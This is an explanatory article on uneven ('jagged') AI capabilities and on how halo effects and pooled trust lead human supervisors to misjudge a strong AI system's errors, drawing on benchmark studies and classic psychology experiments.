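# Uneven AI capabilities and how human supervisors judge a strong system's errors

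## What an uneven capability profile is and how it is measured

An AI system has an uneven capability profile when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks follow a markedly different pattern from those of people. Researchers also call this jaggedness. A jagged system may outperform most experts at one kind of work and make mistakes at another that looks far easier. This makes the system harder to supervise, because people are used to guessing the quality of a colleague's unseen work from the work they have seen.

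*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that AI capabilities are uneven to Hans Moravec, who found in 1988 that high-level reasoning took a machine little computation compared with basic perception. The word "jagged" came later and caught on after a 2023 experiment with management consultants.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading language models of late 2026, is a clear example of an uneven profile. It scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that runs up to research level, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. But it gets some simple questions about pictures wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested it and 17 other models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model has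 to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models, from more than one company, fail these two.

The prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and the researchers ran every prompt several times. GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on a single try. Its chance of getting all sixteen tries at a family right, four at each prompt, averaged 83.4% overall and 73.9% for families that test vision. If the mistakes fell at random, a success rate of 96.8% would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 59% of the time (0.968 to the power of 16). The actual figure is higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few prompts that the model repeatedly gets wrong, while it answers most prompts correctly every time.

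Single human raters, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original prompts right, so GPT-6 Astra does better than a person on an average try. But people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of prompts. On a larger pool of 315 candidate prompts, people did worst at mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best at vision (84%). The 18 models showed the reverse pattern on the prompts that survived selection, from 98% in mathematics down to 83% in vision. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People are least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in a picture are among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

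Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed and that at least three of four people could solve. The failure rates they report therefore don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The reversed order of difficulty is a more reliable finding, because the five models the team used as a panel while writing the prompts also showed it on the full pool of prompts.

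Figures of this kind go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of the previous generation, had a 54.2% chance of getting all sixteen tries right, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, has a 92.4% chance. Published results on reading analogue clocks, long a favourite example of jaggedness, are also dated. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, people score 90.7% and the best listed model scores 39.4%, but the list consists of older systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not show how well a December 2026 model reads clocks.

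The kind of gap may be changing too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and concluded that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick had the model rebuild a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The facts held up, but the first version was dull, and the model wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm without considering what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each fault, which the model then fixed within minutes. His conclusion goes too far, at least for pictures, because in Kelly and colleagues' test the same model had only a 62.4% chance of getting through a vision family without a failure. But other observers also report gaps in judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely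 hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

Ordinary office work also shows a gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Their successors also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A reviewer can catch a miscounted mug by looking again, but has to know the poet to catch a confident misreading of a poem.

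### The supervisor's task and calibrated trust

A supervisor is a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's work. A reviewer makes that decision for each item, such as a contract clause, a scan or a change to a program. Either can redo the work, check part of it or let it through.

A reviewer relies on a system when they let its work through. Trust is the expectation of reliability behind that decision, but a reviewer can rely on a system without trusting it, as when they are short of time and pass work they doubt. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. If the system makes one error in every ten cases, a reviewer who expects one in a hundred trusts it too much, and a reviewer who expects one in two trusts it too little.

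Lee and See pointed out in 2004 that trust can apply to one function or to a whole system. Trusting a whole system to the same degree does little harm if its functions are about equally reliable. If its capabilities are uneven, a single level of trust is wrong for most tasks, even when it is right on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% overall on the sixteen-try test, but 92.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 73.9% on vision. A supervisor who relied on the overall figure for every task would check the mathematical and rule-following work more than necessary and the vision work too little.

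Morris and colleagues expect users to err mostly by trusting a system too much. They suggest that users who see a system do something brilliant overestimate the quality of its worst work. Psychologists call a similar tendency in judgements of people the halo effect. Morris and colleagues propose showing users a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses so that they can decide how much to trust it on each task. They acknowledge that this information might confuse people instead, and they offer no experiment to test whether it does.

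They also distinguish the profile that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure from the one that users perceive. A user who writes poor instructions may never see the strengths that the developer measured, or the benchmark may leave out tasks that the user cares about. In either case, even an attentive supervisor can misjudge the system.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose a way to quantify jaggedness. It starts with a list of tasks, which might be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the jobs that people actually give to AI systems. Theories of human cognition supply ten to twenty broad headings, few enough to show to a user, but a law firm may not learn much about contract review from a score for "memory". Catalogues of occupational skills describe work more directly, but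 can have about 14,000 entries.

The next step is to set a human baseline for each task, using the average score μ of a group of people and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely their scores vary. The group can be adults in general or experts in the task. A baseline is necessary because tests differ in difficulty and people are uneven too. By this definition, a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

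The model's own score on the task, x, then becomes a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Some models are so far beyond people at certain tasks that a single z-score would outweigh the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C. If C is 3, for example, scores above 3 count as 3 and scores below −3 count as −3. The jaggedness profile is the resulting set of scores, one for each task.

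The jaggedness index J condenses the profile into a single figure, the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. For N tasks with a mean z-score of z̄,

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

The index runs from 0 to C. It is 0 if the model is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it on every task, so a uniformly poor model and a uniformly excellent one both score 0.

The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions. The human baseline is an average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and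 each is about 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a great deal on the puzzles.

| Model | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these figures, the newer model is both stronger and smoother. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to support a broader conclusion. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 entirely because the score on one set of puzzles rose from 41% to 75%, and another pair of tests could have shown the opposite trend.

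The example has other weaknesses that a longer list of tasks would not fix by itself. Its mathematics baseline comes from experts, while its puzzle baseline comes from people in general. If both baselines came from the general public, the mathematics scores would be much higher and both models would look more jagged. The tests also have maximum scores, so a model with full marks on both would get z-scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, giving a J of 0.47 even though it made no mistakes. Clipping can instead understate jaggedness, since two skills that are 4 and 10 standard deviations above the human average both count as 3.

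The profile is more useful to a supervisor than the index. A reviewer deciding where to look needs to know whether the system is weak at arithmetic or vision, and a J of 1.50 does not show which.

### How far strength in one area predicts strength in another

Someone who writes good code usually reasons well in other ways, so it can be reasonable to generalise from one task to another. If the same were true of AI systems, a supervisor would lose little by doing so. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one skill can often predict similar ones in people but not in AI, though statistics on benchmark scores suggest this claim needs qualification.

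The main analysis is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3. Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to a table of models and their benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems. This means that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

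The next component was small, barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models at its high end were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer as agents, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The bottom five were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI sets out two interpretations of the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds. But if no developer has worked on a supervisor's task, a strong general record is good evidence about that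 task in the deep world and weak evidence in the contingent one.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent reading because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product. It rightly calls this evidence weak, because the component is borderline. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material also favours this reading. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders do not know what the training data contain.

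A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares benchmarks in pairs. For each pair it ranks the models on both and computes the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median is 0.73. For benchmarks of the same category, such as two tests of coding, it is 0.79, and for benchmarks of different categories 0.68. (One passage of the analysis lists the two figures in the opposite order, but Epoch AI's conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories fits only this assignment.)

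The correlation between systems' scores on two tasks determines how well a score on task A predicts a score on task B. If each score is expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of comparable systems, the best straight-line prediction for B is the score on A times the correlation. A system 2 standard deviations above average on A should be about 1.4 above average on B if the correlation is 0.7, and only 0.4 if it is 0.2. A lower correlation also makes the prediction less certain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that this system is below average on B is about one in forty with a correlation of 0.7 and about one in three with a correlation of 0.2.

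A supervisor might conclude that 0.7 is near enough to Epoch AI's median and generalise with some confidence. There are two reasons not to.

Differences in model age can raise the correlation between benchmark scores. Epoch AI's data include models released years apart, and newer models beat older ones on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers systems from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. In an extreme case, every score is the sum of general progress over time and a skill specific to the task, and the specific skills are uncorrelated. The correlation between two tasks is then zero among models released at the same time. Across all years it is T / (T + S), where T is the variance due to progress and S is the variance due to the specific skill. If T is three times S, the correlation is 0.75, slightly above Epoch AI's median, and all of it is due to differences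 in release date. Real data are surely less extreme. But a supervisor usually wants to know about one current system and already knows its release date, so the part of the correlation that comes from age is of little help.

The ranking of models from the same period changes from task to task. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

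The other reason would apply even if all the models had come out on the same day. A correlation across models measures whether the models that are better at A are also better at B, not whether any one model is as good at B as at A by human standards. Suppose every model scored 3 human standard deviations higher in mathematics than in visual reasoning, and each new release improved both by the same amount. The correlation across models would be 1, but each model would have a J of 1.5. General capability and jaggedness are therefore compatible, and a supervisor learns little about one by reading about the other.

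*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems and finds that the systems differ in overall level but have profiles of broadly the same shape. Language, social cognition and memory for facts are among the strongest abilities in every system. Planning of actions and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. Supervisors can therefore apply some of what they know about one system's weaknesses to another. However, a second model may be a poor check on the first, because it may share the same weaknesses. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial families, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant.

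A model's result on one prompt can be a poor predictor of its result on a very similar one. Kelly and colleagues measured how strongly failures correlate across similar prompts in the same family. For the twelve best models, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.20. In most families where one of these models failed at all (61% to 85% of them, depending on the model), it failed on exactly one of the four prompts and got the other three right on every try. The 0.2 in the worked example is therefore plausible for a current system. Failure is unlikely on tasks this easy, but a correct answer to one prompt does little to rule out a failure on a similar one.

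### Why capabilities are uneven

Most explanations of jaggedness start from training. Two common ones are that developers train hardest on what they can check and that the training data cover some tasks far better than others.

Much recent training works by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that succeed. This method suits mathematics and programming but not taste in poetry. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more jagged by improving them in particular areas, but they present this as a possibility to investigate and report no test of it. The pattern of late 2026 fits the suggestion, with models strong in research-level mathematics while Mollick complained about their judgement. Measurement may exaggerate the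 models' strengths. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks, too, are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test itself.

According to the argument from uneven data, a language model learns from what people have written, so it performs well on tasks that resemble familiar material and less well on others. The Yale Review cites GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. It also describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Accuracy fell in every model they tested. These are older systems, and current ones do far better at arithmetic. But in Kelly and colleagues' data, 8% of the wrong answers from the 18 models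 still involved this kind of error, in which the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed.

Neither explanation obviously covers vision, the source of 73% of those wrong answers. The number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as a sum. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also helps much less with vision than with other tasks. More reasoning raised the chance that Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, would get all sixteen tries right by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points for vision. This suggests a fault in how the models take in the picture, which more reasoning cannot fix.

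Researchers disagree on whether the unevenness will last. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted in The Yale Review, calls it "a very fundamental thing" that models generalise much worse than people. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure but concede that it could be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, provided developers can keep paying for the data and computing power. If Epoch AI is right, the gaps will close first where a developer has noticed them and has a reason to pay, and a supervisor with an unusual task may wait longest.

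## The halo effect and the reputation of experts

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression, or of one striking quality, to influence judgements of other qualities. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. A few years earlier, he had noticed that managers at two large companies tended to give an employee similar marks for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, as if they could not tell these qualities apart. He found the same pattern in the US Army, where officers rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character.

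*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports Thorndike's figures for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets. His marks for intelligence correlated 0.51 with his marks for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. The correlations for three other raters were lower on average, at 0.31 between physique and intelligence, 0.39 between physique and leadership, and 0.28 between physique and character. Eight judges also rated cadets on general ability as an officer and on flying, a much more specialised skill, and the average correlation between the two ratings was 0.67.

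Thorndike thought these correlations too high and too even. Intelligence has little to do with physique and surely more to do with leadership, but in the first officer's marks it correlated almost as strongly with physique as with leadership. Careless marking can't explain this, because random mistakes usually make marks correlate less than the qualities themselves do. Thorndike concluded that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every mark.

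Thorndike believed that raters could not resist the halo effect even when they had good information about each quality. A milder explanation is that raters use their general impression only to fill gaps in what they know, as when a voter who likes a politician assumes that the politician is also honest. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested Thorndike's stronger claim by showing raters everything they needed to judge each quality directly.

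Researchers filmed two interviews of about seven minutes each with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked French accent. In one he was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students would not otherwise do the reading. Half of a group of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan saw the warm interview, and half saw the cold one. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

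Average liking was 5.48 on an eight-point scale in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but nearly everyone in the cold group found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm part. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. Without sound, the students couldn't judge whether he also softened his accent, so the result for accent is less secure.

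The students did not notice the influence. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking the teacher had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. In a separate group, students who had seen the cold interview reported the reverse influence, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Many held to their answers when the experimenters pressed them. One said, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it". A supervisor who sincerely reports judging each piece of work on its merits may therefore be mistaken.

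Whether an accent is irritating has no correct answer, so the experiment shows that an impression changed people's tastes but not that it led them into error. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to a reviewer's job. Male college students marked an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large for a poor essay, even though the students had the whole text in front of them.

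### True and illusory halo

Some qualities really do go together, so a rater who gives someone similar marks for two of them may be right. In a 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, the psychologist William Cooper separated the real relationship from what the rater adds. True halo is the correlation between the qualities themselves. Illusory halo is the observed correlation between the ratings minus the real one:

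illusory halo = r(ratings) − r(qualities)

Suppose a law firm tests its junior lawyers on legal research and writing, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.2. A partner who has not seen the scores rates the same lawyers on both skills, and those ratings correlate at 0.36. If the tests measure the two skills accurately, true halo is 0.2 and illusory halo is the remaining 0.16.

An overall impression can produce this difference. Say that the partner judges each skill accurately but adds half a mark for every mark by which a lawyer's confident manner exceeds the average, and that confidence has nothing to do with either skill. If research, writing and confidence all vary by the same amount (a variance of 1), the impression adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance of each rating and to the covariance between them. The correlation between the ratings becomes

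(0.2 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.36

Now suppose the partner also makes random mistakes, separately for each skill, with a variance of 1. The mistakes increase the variance of the ratings but not their covariance, so the correlation falls to 0.45 / 2.25 = 0.20. Illusory halo is now zero by the formula, even though the lawyer's confidence still affects every rating as much as before. The formula gives the net result of everything that raises or lowers the correlation, so an illusory halo of zero does not prove that a rater is free of bias.

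Without the test scores, the firm could not calculate illusory halo. A correlation of 0.36 between ratings might come from an unbiased partner rating skills that really correlate at 0.36, or from a biased partner rating skills that are uncorrelated. Thorndike's figures have the same weakness, because his case for a halo depended on how closely he thought physique and intelligence could be related. Nisbett and Wilson point out another way for ratings to correlate without a halo. A football player may like hearty men and admire muscular ones, and a drama student may like witty men and admire lean ones. If hearty men are often muscular and witty men often lean, each student's ratings of charm and looks will correlate, though neither judgement has influenced the other.

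By the early 1990s this problem had led some specialists to question much of the research on workplace ratings. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that the traditional view of halo as a common and harmful rater error was wrong or doubtful in all its main parts. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, partly because these measures mix true and illusory halo. A critical review, *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that different measures of halo agreed poorly with one another and were unrelated to the accuracy of the ratings. An employer therefore can't identify bad raters just by looking for those who give each person similar marks on every quality.

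The correlations that Epoch AI calculated between AI models' benchmark scores are the counterpart of true halo. But a supervisor may be judging only one system, which is not enough to calculate a correlation across systems. An overall impression can then make every judgement too favourable without any correlation to show it. Experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's avoid this problem by changing the overall impression while keeping what is judged the same.

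### A Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used this approach to study the effect of a scientist's reputation. The test material was a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua's had 42. Both men were on the team that ran the experiment.

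The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each group of reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Some saw the name in the invitation and others only on the manuscript. The main comparison uses 313 reports from researchers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, so the author's reputation could not have affected who agreed to review.

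| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Advised rejection | Advised minor revision or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They had little to gain by flattering Smith, since he would not learn who they were, and probably few of them knew him personally. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers, consciously or not, credited the paper with the quality of Smith's earlier work.

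Reviewers can reasonably give some weight to an author's record on points they can't check, such as how carefully the author handled the data. But the difference in advice was very large, and the groups also differed on questions that reviewers could largely answer from the manuscript. The experiment does not show which verdict was correct. Almost half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the paper, so it may have been a borderline case where a name had unusual influence. The experiment also covered only one paper in one journal.

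The effect of prestige is much weaker in some other settings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a short research abstract. The text was the same within each field, but the authors appeared to work at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious one, or a less prestigious university in another country. Across the six fields, the estimated effects of university and country were close to zero, and their 99% confidence intervals ruled out differences of more than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

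These findings are compatible with those of Huber and colleagues. A university employs researchers of varied ability, so its name is weaker evidence about a paper than a Nobel prize is, and Huber and colleagues kept the university constant. Nielsen and colleagues also used an online survey in which the answers had no consequences. They describe an experiment at a prestigious computer-science conference, where the decisions were real. Two reviewers who knew the authors' identities and two who did not assessed each of 500 papers, and those who knew favoured papers from top-ranked universities. Reputation does affect expert reviewers, but the size of the effect seems to depend on what the reputation is for and on what the reviewer is doing.

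### Credibility outside one's field

An expertise halo is a halo effect in which proven skill in one field makes a person more credible in fields where they have not shown any. Huber and colleagues did not test this, because finance is close to an economist's own field. Their reviewers gave one piece of the economist's work credit for another of much the same kind.

*Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks and colleagues, 2019) did involve two unrelated areas, politics and sorting shapes. Participants had repeated chances to learn several other people's political opinions and to see how well those people sorted geometric shapes into categories. The participants then sorted shapes themselves, were paid for correct answers, and could choose whose advice to hear. They came to believe, wrongly, that the people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes. They asked these people for advice more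 often and gave their advice more weight, even after seeing evidence that someone else was better. A second group of participants behaved the same way.

Sorting shapes has right answers, and the experimenters made sure that political agreement was unrelated to skill at the task. True halo was therefore zero, and all the extra skill that participants attributed to people who shared their politics was illusory. Participants made this error even though they had a direct record of each person's skill. But they were influenced by political agreement, which is not a form of skill. Neither experiment tests whether proven skill in one field earns a person undue trust in an unrelated one, so the evidence for an expertise halo in the strict sense is indirect.

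In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts "trespassers" when they pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel prizes, who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Ballantyne thinks such experts should be much less confident than they usually are, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistakes.

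Ballantyne also recognises that many questions belong to more than one field. Whether a chemical in drinking water causes cancer, for example, is a question for chemists, doctors and statisticians. Outsiders can help with such questions, and some of their skills may transfer. But he argues that experts need a reason to believe that a particular skill transfers, and that success in their own field is not such a reason. This is a philosophical argument about what experts ought to believe, not a measurement of how far audiences believe them. It suggests that an expertise halo would be hard to correct, because the audience can't rely on the expert to point out where the expertise ends.

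### Authority, liking and fluent writing

Several other influences can make an expert's claim more persuasive, and researchers don't always distinguish them. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, for instance, treats "authority bias", "the halo effect" and "status bias" as names for the same thing. The differences matter because a measure that reduces one may have no effect on another.

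A person who defers to authority accepts a claim because of the speaker's position. For example, a junior doctor may follow a consultant's instruction while privately thinking it wrong. An expertise halo changes what the junior doctor thinks, and it would persist even if the consultant retired and lost all power over others. Experimenters could separate the two effects by varying a speaker's rank while keeping the speaker's record of skill the same.

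A halo effect can start from warmth rather than expertise, so that liking someone affects judgements of their ability without any evidence of skill. In a later experiment on first impressions, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who believed that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold. It made no difference whether they thought he was a professor of physical education or of social psychology.

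The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers thought an author less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words. A clear style can therefore win credit for a writer the reader knows nothing about. Blind review hides the author's name but doesn't remove this advantage. Style can't explain the result of Huber and colleagues, whose reviewers all read the same manuscript, and liking probably doesn't either. But a Nobel prize is both evidence of skill and a mark of rank, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

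Suppose a prize-winning physicist writes a newspaper article during an epidemic. In one week, reported cases have risen from 100 to 400 a day. The physicist calculates that infections are doubling every three and a half days and forecasts that hospitals will soon be full. A reader who has never studied epidemics finds this convincing.

Part of that confidence is justified. Physicists work with exponential growth and differential equations all the time, and the same mathematics describes the early spread of a disease. The prize is a good reason to expect the physicist to calculate the doubling time correctly, and the calculation is correct. But if laboratories ran four times as many tests at the end of the week as at the beginning, and the share of positive results did not change, infections may not have risen at all. An epidemiologist would ask about testing first. A person can be skilled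 at solving equations without knowing how health authorities collect their figures, and a reader who trusts the choice of data because the equations are right has fallen for an expertise halo.

Changing one detail at a time helps to identify what persuaded the reader. If the same article by an unknown author would have been equally convincing, the style or the argument persuaded them. A reader who believes the physicist only as long as the physicist seems likeable is influenced by liking. A hospital manager who doubts the forecast but cancels operations because the physicist chairs the government's advisory committee is deferring to authority. The expertise halo and a sound inference are the hardest to tell apart, because both start from the same prize. To distinguish them, the reader has to break the forecast into steps and ask which ones a physicist would know how to do. That takes some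 knowledge of epidemiology, and a reader without it can't easily tell how much of their trust is justified.

It also matters whom the expert is compared with. A prize-winning physicist probably knows more about epidemics than a person picked at random, because general ability and mathematics help. This does not mean that the physicist knows more than an ordinary epidemiologist with no prizes, which is the comparison the reader usually needs.

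### Ratings of chatbots

Users' impressions of one quality in a chatbot can also affect how they judge its other qualities. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, recruited 115 people, mostly students, and assigned 58 of them to a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, instructed to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each quality. Each participant talked to it about one subject, such as biology or relationship advice, in all nine combinations of warmth and competence, and rated it on seven-point scales after each one.

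Competence had the largest effect on trust, as it should. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points and perceived usefulness by 3.0. Warmth also raised them, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. The effect of warmth on trust did not detectably depend on the chatbot's competence, so warmth raised trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one.

Competence, in turn, affected only some other judgements. Users rated a more competent chatbot about 0.8 points more similar to themselves but not significantly more human-like, whereas warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points. This does not fit the idea that a single general impression affects all judgements equally.

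These results are weaker evidence of a halo than Nisbett and Wilson's. The silent films showed that the instructor looked much the same in both interviews, but the warm and cold chatbots wrote different replies. A model told to show as little warmth as possible might give shorter or less helpful answers, which users would be right to find less useful. Kadambi and colleagues report users' ratings but no independent score of the replies' accuracy, so their results cannot show how much of the effect was illusory. Each participant also discussed only one subject, so the experiment does not show whether competence in biology would have made the chatbot more credible on relationships.

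People clearly let one quality colour their judgement of another in chatbots as well as in humans, but a chatbot's warmth and fluency are less informative than a person's. A person's warmth is at least part of their character, while a developer can make a chatbot warmer by changing its instructions, as Kadambi and colleagues did, without making it more skilful. A person who writes easily about tax law has probably spent time on the subject, whereas a language model writes easily about almost anything, including subjects on which it is often wrong.

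A reviewer also faces less social pressure when judging a chatbot than when judging a human expert. The chatbot has no rank and can't take offence, and people are slower to defer to a machine merely because of its position. However, a manager who has bought the system may still want the reviewer to approve its work.

On the other hand, it is harder to notice when a machine is outside its field than when a human expert is. Readers who know an author's degree and department can at least ask why a physicist is writing about epidemics. A general-purpose chatbot has no degree or department, and it answers questions about physics and epidemiology in the same tone, with nothing to show where its proven skill ends.

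## How people predict a system's skill on one task from its results on another

Supervisors can rarely test an AI system on every kind of work they plan to give it, so they often have to predict its accuracy on one task from its results on another. Researchers have studied these predictions since the early 1990s. The first experiments used simulated industrial and aviation equipment with several automated parts, and tested whether people judge each part separately or form one opinion of the whole machine.

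### System-wide trust

Trust is component-specific if a fault in one part lowers a person's trust in that part only. It is system-wide if the fault also changes their trust in the other parts. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the evidence for each. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed. Trust was component-specific, because people's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

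Aviation studies have mostly found that people's experience with one automated aid affects how they judge another. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people carried out a tracking task in a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The two aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

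Suppose one aid is always right and another is right 75% of the time. A person who pools them completely will expect each to be right 87.5% of the time, and so will trust the perfect aid too little and the faulty one too much. With eight aids, seven perfect and one right 70% of the time, the pooled figure is about 96%, which is nearly correct for the seven perfect aids but 26 points too high for the faulty one. An AI system with many strengths and a few weaknesses is more like the set of eight.

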